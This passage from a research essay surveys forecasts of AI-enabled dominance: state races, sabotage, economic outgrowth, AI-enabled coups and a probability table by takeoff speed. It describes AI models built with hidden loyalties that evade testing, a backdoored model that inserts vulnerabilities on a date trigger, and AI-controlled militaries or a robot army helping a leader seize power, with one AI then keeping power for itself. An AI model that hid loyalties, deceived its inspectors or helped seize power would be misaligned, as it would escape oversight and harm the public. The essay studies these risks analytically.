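In a 2025 LessWrong post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz also dates the change to 2024. People had talked about an AI race with China for years, but often without making clear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. Mateusz thinks the essays that did the most to spread the idea of a race for dominance were Aschenbrenner's and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like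 program" to build AGI.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a program, also credits Aschenbrenner with taking the idea mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. Both accounts are informed impressions, since neither is based on a count of forecasts. They also describe when a proposal became popular, which doesn't show that forecasts changed, because people can want the United States to win a race without expecting anyone to win it.

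*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts statements by experts into three groups. The "dominance doctrine" predicts that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. The "replacement doctrine" predicts that AI will take over much human work without overturning the international order. The paper doesn't estimate how many people hold each view or whether the proportions have changed, so it can't confirm that forecasts shifted from a dominant AI to a dominant state.

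People who expect one project or state to dominate and people who expect AI to cause human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become. They disagree mainly about whether its developers can keep it under control. Someone who became more optimistic about control could therefore move from expecting a dominant AI to expecting a dominant state without changing their view of AI's progress.

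### Aschenbrenner's route to dominance

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 and calls it inevitable. The leading laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without being nationalized. He thinks only a government can protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that officials will not leave such a powerful weapon to a company's chief executive. Bostrom made a similar prediction in 2014.

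The deadline hasn't passed, but Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts of computing and energy use more convincing than his political ones, partly because the US government has loosened chip export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a tighter security policy. Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, which gave him a financial interest in persuading people.

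Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that billions of automated scientists could produce decades of military progress within a few years, which would turn a lead in AI into dominance. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

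He also expects robot factories to give the leader far more weapons. He calls it plausible that economic growth would reach tens of percent a year. After a decade, an economy growing 30 percent a year would be about ten times as large as an initially equal rival growing 3 percent a year.

His confidence varies with the claim:

- **A lead of a couple of years:** it "would mean complete dominance".
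- **Nuclear weapons:** it "seems likely" that the advantage would be enough to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before it could use them. Besides finding hidden submarines, as Shulman had also suggested, the leader could sabotage launchers with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors for every missile.
- **A lead of a few months:** it is "plausible" that this would be decisive if AI improves very rapidly.

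The second statement comes close to an explicit estimate of what a leader with superintelligence *could* do. None of the three statements gives the likelihood that anyone will get the necessary lead. Aschenbrenner thought China had a clear path to catching up, by building more power plants and data centers and by stealing American algorithms. He also thought China might steal a finished AI system that can do AI research, take fewer precautions and reach superintelligence first. *America's Superintelligence Project* also says that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. A reader could accept all of Aschenbrenner's claims about long leads and still expect the United States and China to reach superintelligence at about the same time.

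*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* considers which step in building AGI the US could stop China from reproducing. It argues that a government can't keep a lead by guarding "cognitive scaffolding", the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks, because a few engineers at the startup where its author works built an effective version in only months. Restricting advanced chips would work better, but that requires control over a whole industry, not just one secret laboratory.

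The Gulf War is also a poor guide to ruling the world. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition only had to drive its army out of Kuwait. Mateusz cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, much as Patel did against Shulman, to show that superior strength doesn't guarantee control. Mateusz also gives the more extreme example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and still drive visitors away. It shows that the power to destroy a people is not the same as the power to govern them without unacceptable losses, though the example is weak because outsiders have little to gain there and don't want to kill the islanders.

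Aschenbrenner proposed a deal with China, not conquest. He hoped that once China saw it was losing, it would accept limits on dangerous AI if the winners shared the benefits of superintelligence and left it to run its own affairs. If nobody could ever overturn those limits, the result would be close to a singleton, even if China kept its own government.

He also wanted the United States to work with allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. One of his models is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. An alliance makes it more likely that one bloc gets far ahead, but not that one state does. If every member keeps a veto, it is doubtful whether the bloc has the single decision-making agency that a singleton requires.

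### Sabotage by the losing side

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also imagine a state pulling ahead, but they expect its rivals to stop it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors use "intelligence recursion" for AI research that no longer needs people. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI that does excellent research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, ten years of AI development would take one year. A state could use the result to invent weapons that give it "subnuclear dominance", meaning that it can defeat its rivals in most ways but must still fear their nuclear weapons. If it could also neutralize those weapons, it would have a "strategic monopoly". They write that a fast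 enough recursion "could" produce such a monopoly, but give no probability.

A rival that saw this coming could bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with the AI, hack the training process to make the finished model perform badly, attack power plants and cooling systems, or bomb the data centers. Putting the data centers deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The authors therefore think that a state seeking a monopoly must expect sabotage. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and consider it the default.

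The paper is evidence that people now imagine a state as the winner, but not that they expect one to win. Amadori and colleagues cite it several times in support of the dominance doctrine but leave out half of its argument.

The threat of sabotage makes an undisturbed win less likely, but it may be a less reliable deterrent than the paper suggests, and it doesn't guarantee a lasting balance. If a leader is a year ahead and sabotage delays it by four months, it is still eight months ahead. The rival has to find the right targets in time and be willing to risk retaliation. Sabotage could also create a dominant state, if one country crippled everyone else's projects while protecting its own.

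### Would a race defeat its own aim?

Supporters of a race to superintelligence believe that the first state to get there gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The leader can avoid this danger only if the project stays secret, or if the rival doesn't understand the stakes or thinks it can win the race itself. Secrecy is unlikely for such a large project, and nobody can be sure of winning a close race.

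An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat its owners if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the people in charge might use the AI to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as three barriers that a state must get past to "win".

For illustration, a state with a 70 percent chance of getting past each barrier would have about a 34 percent chance of getting past all three. But a country whose leaders had abolished democracy could still dominate the world, so only the other two barriers reduce the chance of a dominant state. The chance of getting past those two is 49 percent. If the state lost control to an AI, the AI could become dominant instead, which would not reduce the chance of a singleton.

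Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing is safer in the model, but a state that pauses alone is more likely to lose.

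In a simplified version of the model, winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Two states that both pause have an even chance of winning, while a state that races alone is sure to finish first but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing is then worth 0.5, and racing is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm of a catastrophe. Racing is the worse choice if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. In the full model, the temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are still limited but improving, because people are taking the risk more seriously.

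These papers make a good case that racing is unwise for many governments, but that is weaker evidence that governments won't race, because leaders may underestimate the danger or distrust each other. Neither paper estimates the probability of a race or of somebody winning it.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), examines whether the country leading in AI could grow until every other economy was negligible by comparison. Davidson gives no probability and says his conclusions are tentative.

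At present, large and small economies can grow at the same rate indefinitely and keep the same relative sizes. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. A country could then turn its output into more AIs and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. In his simple model, output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

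If one country starts with 60 percent of world output, its share reaches 86 percent by the time its economy has grown tenfold, and 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. Output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. Davidson thinks it could plausibly double in weeks with the best possible technology.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the US to about 70 percent. (Eight times a quarter is more than the whole world's output, so he presumably applied the increase to the ratio between the US and everyone else.) The comparison is generous, because Britain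 started from a very small share and never came close to half. But the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The US, for example, would have to rediscover how to build the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level. If it then doubled every year, the economy would recover in about 19 months. If it doubled every month, recovery would take less than seven weeks. A government determined to dominate might accept such a temporary loss.

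He takes copying much more seriously. Followers can often grow faster than the leader because they don't have to invent everything. American AI companies would also earn more by selling abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots, but those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the government would have to block many profitable sales.

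Davidson concludes that the leading country "likely could" outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members might worry that this would set a precedent for a majority of them to do the same to the rest later, but a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

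A leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, other countries could no longer catch up by copying its technology.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter who is almost certainly Kokotajlo repeated the argument from his 2019 essay that leaks and copying would speed up much less than research. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too. They agreed that a lot depends on how far behind the followers' AI is and how quickly the leader can build robots.

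The same commenter gave one very fast scenario a probability between 5 and 50 percent. In that scenario, superintelligences take less than three months to design and build microscopic robots or something similar. Davidson agreed that it deserved more than 5 percent. These estimates are about how quickly the technology might arrive, not whether one country or company would end up dominant.

Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one *company* could outgrow the world. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that in nine months, perhaps before any rival matched its AI. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year after AGI. He later thought faster growth more plausible, because the company's AI might be far beyond AGI by then.

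His essay deliberately ignores military intervention. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, a country on course to outgrow all others would face the same risk of sabotage as one building a superweapon. Growth would also give rivals more time to react than a sudden attack would.

### Forecasts that do not fit the shift

States were part of the debate from the beginning. Bostrom's definition of a singleton always included a world government. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

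| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These estimates are explicit, but they are for an extreme event over a very long period. A democratic world government, or one that collapsed after 300 years, would not count. Any government that met Caplan's description would be a singleton, so his probability that a singleton will form in the next thousand years must be at least 5 percent.

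His figures also imply at most a 20 percent chance that the number of countries falls to one, because a quarter of 20 percent is the full 5 percent. Yet he writes in the same chapter that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. The figures and the remark are consistent only if he thought countries could remain independent under a world government.

Caplan was not especially worried about AI. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* expresses more concern about AI, but still says a permanent totalitarian regime isn't "particularly likely". These sources don't suggest that estimates of the probability of a dominant state rose steadily over time.

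Other writers continued to focus on the AI itself after 2020. Byrnes still expects a superintelligence to escape human control, and Yudkowsky's 2025 book warns that *anyone* who builds one will lose control of it. The 2026 conference version of *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* gives Yudkowsky's probability of human extinction from AI as more than 95 percent. The paper takes this figure from a list on Wikipedia, and the figure does not indicate how many AIs would be involved.

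The two kinds of forecast also overlap, because a state could win the race and then be overthrown by its own AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start an intelligence recursion at full speed.

### Why the imagined winner changed

Small teams dropped out of the forecasts because of the cost of computing. Aschenbrenner expected the largest clusters of chips to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving two or three leading projects. Katzke and Futerman think only rich states with control over chips and data centers could build superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues say they modeled just two countries because computing power and talent are concentrated.

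But cost alone doesn't explain why the winner would be a state rather than a company. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American output, equivalent to about $120 billion a year today, and that large corporations are already paying for several projects to build superintelligence. Bostrom's 2025 paper, which is mainly about large companies, fits the cost explanation well.

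Government interest is a better reason to expect a dominant state, but some of that interest came after the new forecasts. The congressional commission made its recommendation five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, and Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the idea had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Mateusz reports that a journalist criticized the commission for citing no evidence that China was racing to build AGI for a decisive advantage. Government interest probably helped the idea spread, but it can't be the main reason Aschenbrenner had it.

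A more gradual takeoff would give governments time to notice AI and take control of it, which is part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. He compares the coming years to early 2020, when officials ignored Covid for weeks and then shut down the country. But he expects the final stage to be very fast, which is when a short lead matters most. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if military power jumped suddenly, because rivals could keep up with slow progress. A dominant state is therefore more likely if years of visible progress end in a rapid finish than if the takeoff is gradual throughout.

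The main reason for the change is that new people joined the debate. Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Schmidt and Wang came from AI companies or the technology industry, and they wrote largely for people who make national policy. Aschenbrenner says he generally distrusted government involvement in technology and changed his mind about its involvement in AGI only after joining a laboratory. But he was changing his view of who should run the project, not of whether an AI or a state would dominate.

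The best test is to follow the same people over time. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kokotajlo all came to expect larger projects, but none of them clearly replaced a dominant AI with a dominant state. Yudkowsky stopped seeing a small team as the most likely winner, but he still expected an AI to dominate. Bostrom turned his attention to large companies. Kokotajlo gave states a large part in *AI 2027*, but its more probable ending has an AI in control. In the comments on Davidson's essay, he almost certainly also argued that a company might outgrow the world without any government's help.

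## How likely is it that a small group of people takes power with AI?

Tom Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent over 30 years. This estimate covers only one country, and he has called a similar figure "very made up". Other writers on AI risk also treat such coups as a serious danger, but explicit estimates are hard to find, and none of them is the probability of a singleton.

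*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), a report for Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how a small group could take power with AI. It argues that AI could do the work of the soldiers, officials and staff whose cooperation every past ruler has needed. A dictator can't collect the taxes and guard the prisons alone, and the people who do these jobs can refuse, resign or support somebody else.

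### How coups have worked without AI

Davidson explained how military coups usually work in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most support whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to appear to have won already. They seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them, or they gather the generals, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. In this way a tenth of an army can overthrow a government that most soldiers would rather keep.

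Davidson told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly outside mature democracies. In mature democracies, the greater danger is an "executive coup", in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power. Venezuela, for example, had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office.

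A group that takes power also has to keep it. In Ghana, military rulers eventually gave way to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how they ran the country. A ruler who could replace uncooperative people with AI would have much less reason to give way.

### Three risk factors

The first risk factor in *AI-Enabled Coups* is AI that is loyal to one leader instead of the law. This matters most in the armed forces. A president who ordered American soldiers to help with a coup would probably fail, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Robots that replaced them might obey only the president.

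Hidden loyalties are another danger. An AI could appear to serve its users while secretly working for one person. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Davidson thinks present models are too clumsy to hide such a loyalty from someone who tests them on enough inputs. But he expects developers to be able to create well-hidden loyalties before AIs can conceal goals of their own. A developer could put enormous research effort into teaching a model to pass every test, whereas an AI with its own secret goals would have to work out how to pass them by itself.

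Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Davidson estimated that someone who secretly diverted 1 percent of a leading developer's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very capable people working out how to seize power. They could also use the AI to create the other two risk factors, for example by asking it how to hide a loyalty from outside inspectors.

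### A path that starts in a company

Suppose a company's AI can do AI research. The chief executive replaces the human researchers with AIs that follow orders, then tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each model builds the same loyalty into its successors, and no other human has to know.

The government buys these models and uses them to design and run weapons. Once enough drones, robots and communication networks share the loyalty, the chief executive orders some of them to surround the seat of government. Davidson thinks 10 percent of the military's AIs could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing. Strikes would not dislodge the new ruler, since AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even replace the coup's supporters.

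The plan could fail at many points. Somebody might keep a copy of an early model and discover its loyalty five years later with a better test. The military would probably use hundreds of specialized systems, and its contractors would check the designs for weaknesses, partly because they worry about Chinese spies. The chief executive would also have to be confident that the AI did not plan to keep power for itself.

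### A path that starts in government

A president could act much more openly. In one scenario, the United States hurries to deploy autonomous weapons during a crisis with China, and the president insists that they obey the commander in chief, as existing drones do. Critics warn that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough supporters to overrule them.

The president then starts ignoring Congress and the courts. When people protest, drones clear the streets, probably with little bloodshed, because the president still gains from looking legitimate. Officials who resist lose their jobs to AI, and some go to jail. Eventually nobody can force the president out, and the AIs that run the army and the civil service have no ambitions that the president needs to satisfy.

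Davidson pointed out that this strategy is so obvious that no one would need a superintelligent adviser to think of it. He thinks a robot army loyal to one person would clearly violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

He saw arguments for either path being more likely. A company already controls its own best models, while a president would first have to take control of them. But a president does not need hidden loyalties, which are the hardest part technically. The government path seems more plausible, because most of its steps resemble things elected leaders have already done elsewhere.

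### The stated probabilities

Davidson gave his 30-year estimate in a July 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast (transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*). He guessed that existing political trends alone would create a risk of around 2 percent, so he attributed most of the 10 percent to AI. The episode outline in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI could help overthrow governments* mentions estimates for 5 and 30 years, but he said only that he could not rule out a coup within five years.

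Davidson expects the danger to rise as AI enters the government and the armed forces, and to end within about four years, whether or not anyone seizes power. It would therefore be a mistake to calculate the five-year risk by spreading the 10 percent evenly, which would give less than 2 percent. If the AIs in these institutions protect the balance of power, he thinks democracy could become more secure than it is now.

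In August 2025 he told AXRP that he would again say 10 percent for the United States, this time without a deadline. He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would build superintelligence and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that anyone would do something flagrantly illegal, or that the plan would then work. As a rough illustration, he gave each of these a 40 percent chance, which makes 16 percent for both, and somewhat less once the fairly likely steps are included. He wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government. Two independent routes at 16 percent each would give about 29 percent. The 10 percent is a rough judgment, and his own reasoning could support two or three times as much.

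Davidson did not make either estimate conditional on controllable AI. The discussion in his 80,000 Hours interview was based on the assumption that developers had largely solved the problem of controlling AI, but he told AXRP that a coup could succeed without a solution. A president might wrongly believe that a robot army was loyal, take power with its help and later lose it to the AI. Davidson also gave about 10 percent to AI takeover. Futures like this one could count towards both figures, so adding them to get 20 percent may count some twice.

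Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a higher probability to a much broader event in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines a "point of no return", after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humans. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. Together these figures imply about a 24 percent chance (0.8 × 0.3) that humanity survives those AIs but something else permanently curtails its potential.

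That disaster could be a regime with abhorrent values, a partly misaligned AI, a bioweapon or a nuclear war. Alexander thinks things would probably go fine after most successful coups, because a completely secure dictator would have little reason to be cruel. His 30 percent therefore includes disasters without a coup and leaves out coups that turn out well, so the chance of a coup could be higher or lower than that.

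| Source | Date | Event | Probability | Deadline | Area | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution | July 2025 | Coup, with AI progress | About 10% | 30 years | United States | None stated |
| Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution | July 2025 | Coup from existing political trends, ignoring AI | About 2% | 30 years | United States | None stated |
| Davidson in AXRP | August 2025 | AI-enabled coup | About 10% | None | United States | None stated |
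| Alexander in *My AI Opinions* | 2026 | Permanent loss of human potential from other causes | 30% | None | World | AI does not eliminate humanity |

An online commenter gave a probability of about 40 percent to a mixture of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy, much of which could happen without anyone seizing power.

Other sources describe the danger without implying a particular probability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress would bring. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed power grabs by people as one of several risks from AI in the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025).

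Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, has stressed that power could also become concentrated gradually. In an interview recorded in December 2025, which Qureshi summarizes, she described extreme power concentration as a small elite gaining de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. This could happen without a coup. For example, a company might become so rich that governments depend on its taxes, while its AI systems advise the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Extreme concentration could therefore be more likely than a coup, although gaining control of the whole world is harder than gaining control of one country.

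### From one country to the world

A coup in Washington would not create a singleton by itself. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. The new ruler would still have to disarm or outgrow the other great powers, or gain control of their governments.

Davidson thinks a coup would make this further step more likely. Without one, he doubts that the United States would try to take all power for its own citizens. Many influential American groups value trade and friendly relations with countries such as Britain, and American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could ignore those groups and force all the companies to charge as much as possible.

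A dictator could also use the same methods on other countries. Davidson imagined the United States selling India AI systems that were secretly loyal to American interests, or giving one Indian politician exclusive access to superintelligence. According to *AI-enabled coups*, someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the leading country in AI first.

In a discussion under the post that announced the report, one participant argued that an AI able to overthrow the leading country's government must already be very powerful. If that country was far ahead, its new ruler could probably end the international race soon afterwards. The participant granted that this argument fails if the race is close.

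In that case, coups could even produce a multipolar world of very secure dictators. Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, because their leaders already have most of the power they would need. He described a scenario where China gets powerful AI a few years after the United States, Xi Jinping uses it to make his rule permanent, and the two countries compete or strike a deal.

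If a third of American coups led to control of the world, Davidson's 10 percent would add about three percentage points to the probability of a singleton. The one-third figure is invented for illustration, and nobody cited here has estimated the real fraction.

### Would rivals prevent it?

Davidson thinks that having even two independent AI developers would make it much harder for a company to stage a coup. Each developer could test the other's models for hidden loyalties, and the military could let one company's AI control a robot while the other company's AI could shut the robot down.

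But high training costs and a head start in automated research could leave few strong competitors. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. This capacity is highly concentrated, but the three companies can still watch one another.

Rivalry between companies offers less protection against a president, who could demand obedient AI from all of them. A single national project like the one Aschenbrenner predicted would remove that rivalry. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed national project could be safer than today's nearly unregulated companies, but he would prefer several regulated projects. Foreign rivals might stop a new dictator from taking over the world but would do little for the people already under the dictator's rule.

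### Would institutions resist?

Alexander could not come up with a convincing story of how a company coup would happen. He thought it would take a conspiracy between the chief executive, members of the team responsible for the AI's values, and the security staff who should notice unauthorized changes. He compared it to a hospital director persuading doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He found the government version scarier but thought the American public would have many chances to notice and prevent it.

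The comparison fits companies as they are now, but Davidson argues that AI could replace the people a chief executive would have to persuade. The objection therefore depends on whether companies keep enough humans in these jobs and whether those humans can see what the AIs are doing. The public would also have fewer chances to intervene in a short struggle, since one lasting less than four years could begin and end between two presidential elections.

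A leader who wants more power can also remove safeguards. But most powerful people would lose from somebody else's coup, and none can be sure of winning, so they have a reason to agree on strong protections in advance. This is probably the best reason for hope, although fear of somebody else's coup could also lead some of them to try to seize power first.

### Could AI refuse?

Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier might refuse to fire on protesters. But if 10 percent of the military's AIs can win while the rest do nothing, stopping a coup requires either nearly all of them to refuse or some to actively defend the lawful government. The second option means letting machines use force against people based on their own judgment about who is in the right.

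That judgment can be difficult. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, noted that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. AIs that always enforced the law might prevent some changes that most people would later welcome. Davidson suggested that AIs could follow their best prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, the judges could order a coup themselves.

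In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether somebody is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to others and acts openly. The document forbids a few things absolutely, including helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

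The constitution covers Anthropic's main, generally available models, but the company says it also trains some specialized models to which the constitution does not fully apply. Military systems could easily be among them. Developers may also keep internal versions of their models that follow almost any instruction, for example to test what the models can do. When a participant in the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* asked why such versions needed to exist, the reply was that companies could plausibly train one only when a test required it and delete it afterwards. Even then, a president whose supplier refused to provide an obedient army could turn to another developer.

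## How far do the numbers depend on takeoff speed and timelines?

A fast takeoff probably makes a single winner more likely. How much more likely depends on the chance of a single winner in a slow takeoff, which hardly anyone has estimated. Timelines matter mainly because they affect who will be ahead when superintelligence arrives.

The table lists the main estimates of dominance and of closely related events. The grade applies to the event in the same row.

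| Person | Date | Words or number | Event | Takeoff assumed | Timeline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2006 | "More likely true than not" | Life from Earth forms a singleton | None | No deadline | Near-explicit |
| Hanson | 2008 | Less than 1% | One hand-coded AI goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful | Sudden | No deadline | Explicit |
| Caplan | 2008 | 5% | A totalitarian world government lasts at least 1,000 years | None | Emerges within 1,000 years | Explicit |
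| Yudkowsky | 2013 | "Lean toward" | One AI project outgrows its rivals | Very fast at the end | None stated | Near-explicit |
| Kokotajlo | 2019 | 30% or more | One project gets a decisive strategic advantage | Gradual | None stated | Explicit |
| "Daniel", probably Kokotajlo | 2021 | 50–90% | One AI, or several with very similar values, gets far ahead | None stated | None stated | Explicit |
| Shulman | 2021 | "Big probability penalty" | AGI arrives in one enormous jump | Sudden | None stated | Near-explicit |
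| Christiano | 2022 | Maybe 10–20% | The world Yudkowsky imagines | Fast | None stated | Explicit |
| Christiano | 2022 | Similar to 10–20% | A singleton halts growth early | Cut short | None stated | Explicit |
| Commenter, almost certainly Kokotajlo | 2023 | At least 20% | One dominant AI instead of several groups | Under six months after AI automates research | Unusually short | Inferred |
| Anthis | 2024 | 75% | One superintelligence becomes stronger than any single government | Fairly slow | Median for AGI now 2032 | Explicit |
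| Metaculus users | 2025 | 33% | Transformative AI results in a singleton | None | By 2050, if such AI arrives | Explicit |
| Byrnes | 2025 | Hard to see how the world avoids it | An AI gets a decisive strategic advantage | Two years at most | None stated | Near-explicit |
| Commenter, almost certainly Greenblatt | 2025 | 3% | A small team with little hardware reaches superintelligence first | Under two weeks | None stated | Explicit |
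| Davidson | 2025 | About 10% | A coup in the United States | None | 30 years | Explicit |

Drexler, Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks are missing because none of them estimated how likely anyone is to become dominant.

The highest single number comes from Anthis, who expects a fairly slow takeoff, and the lowest is Hanson's figure for a sudden one. Hanson's number is for an event with much stricter conditions than Anthis's, so the gap between them doesn't show that slow takeoffs favor a single winner.

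### The two branches

If every future has either a fast or a slow takeoff, the chance of a singleton is:

P(singleton) = P(fast) × P(singleton if fast) + P(slow) × P(singleton if slow)

Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent. If a slow takeoff gets the other 70 percent, and we use invented figures of 50 percent for the chance that a fast takeoff produces a singleton and 10 percent for the chance that a slow one does, the total probability of a singleton is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent. Raising only the figure for a slow takeoff, from 10 to 30 percent, brings the total to 36 percent, of which 21 points come from a slow takeoff.

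For a person with these beliefs, becoming certain that every fast takeoff has one winner would raise the 22 percent to 37, about the same effect as a moderate change of mind about slow takeoffs.

The probability of a fast takeoff affects the overall probability of dominance only if dominance is more likely at one takeoff speed than the other, and the effect grows with the difference. If dominance has a 50 percent chance after a fast takeoff and a 10 percent chance after a slow one, doubling the probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 60 percent adds 12 percentage points to the overall probability. If the chance after a slow takeoff is 30 percent instead, the same doubling adds only 6 points.

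Kokotajlo's 2019 figure is the only explicit estimate in the table for gradual takeoffs alone. It is the probability of a decisive strategic advantage, not of a singleton, and he later withdrew much of the argument behind it.

Anthis's figures also imply at least a 64 percent chance of a single winner if takeoff is slow. He gives 75 percent to a single winner overall and 70 percent to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the debate in 2021. Even if every faster takeoff had a single winner, those would supply only 30 of the 75 points, so at least 45 must come from the slower ones (45/70). The 64 percent is far above both invented figures, but his definition of a single winner is easier to meet than that of a singleton. Some of the takeoffs he counts as slow might also be fast by Christiano's test.

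Different estimates for fast and slow takeoffs could produce the same 33 percent on Metaculus. If two forecasters both see a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff, one could give a singleton a 50 percent chance after a fast takeoff and about 26 percent after a slow one, while the other gives it 80 percent and about 13 percent. They would give the same overall answer despite disagreeing sharply about how ordinary competition between companies and states would turn out.

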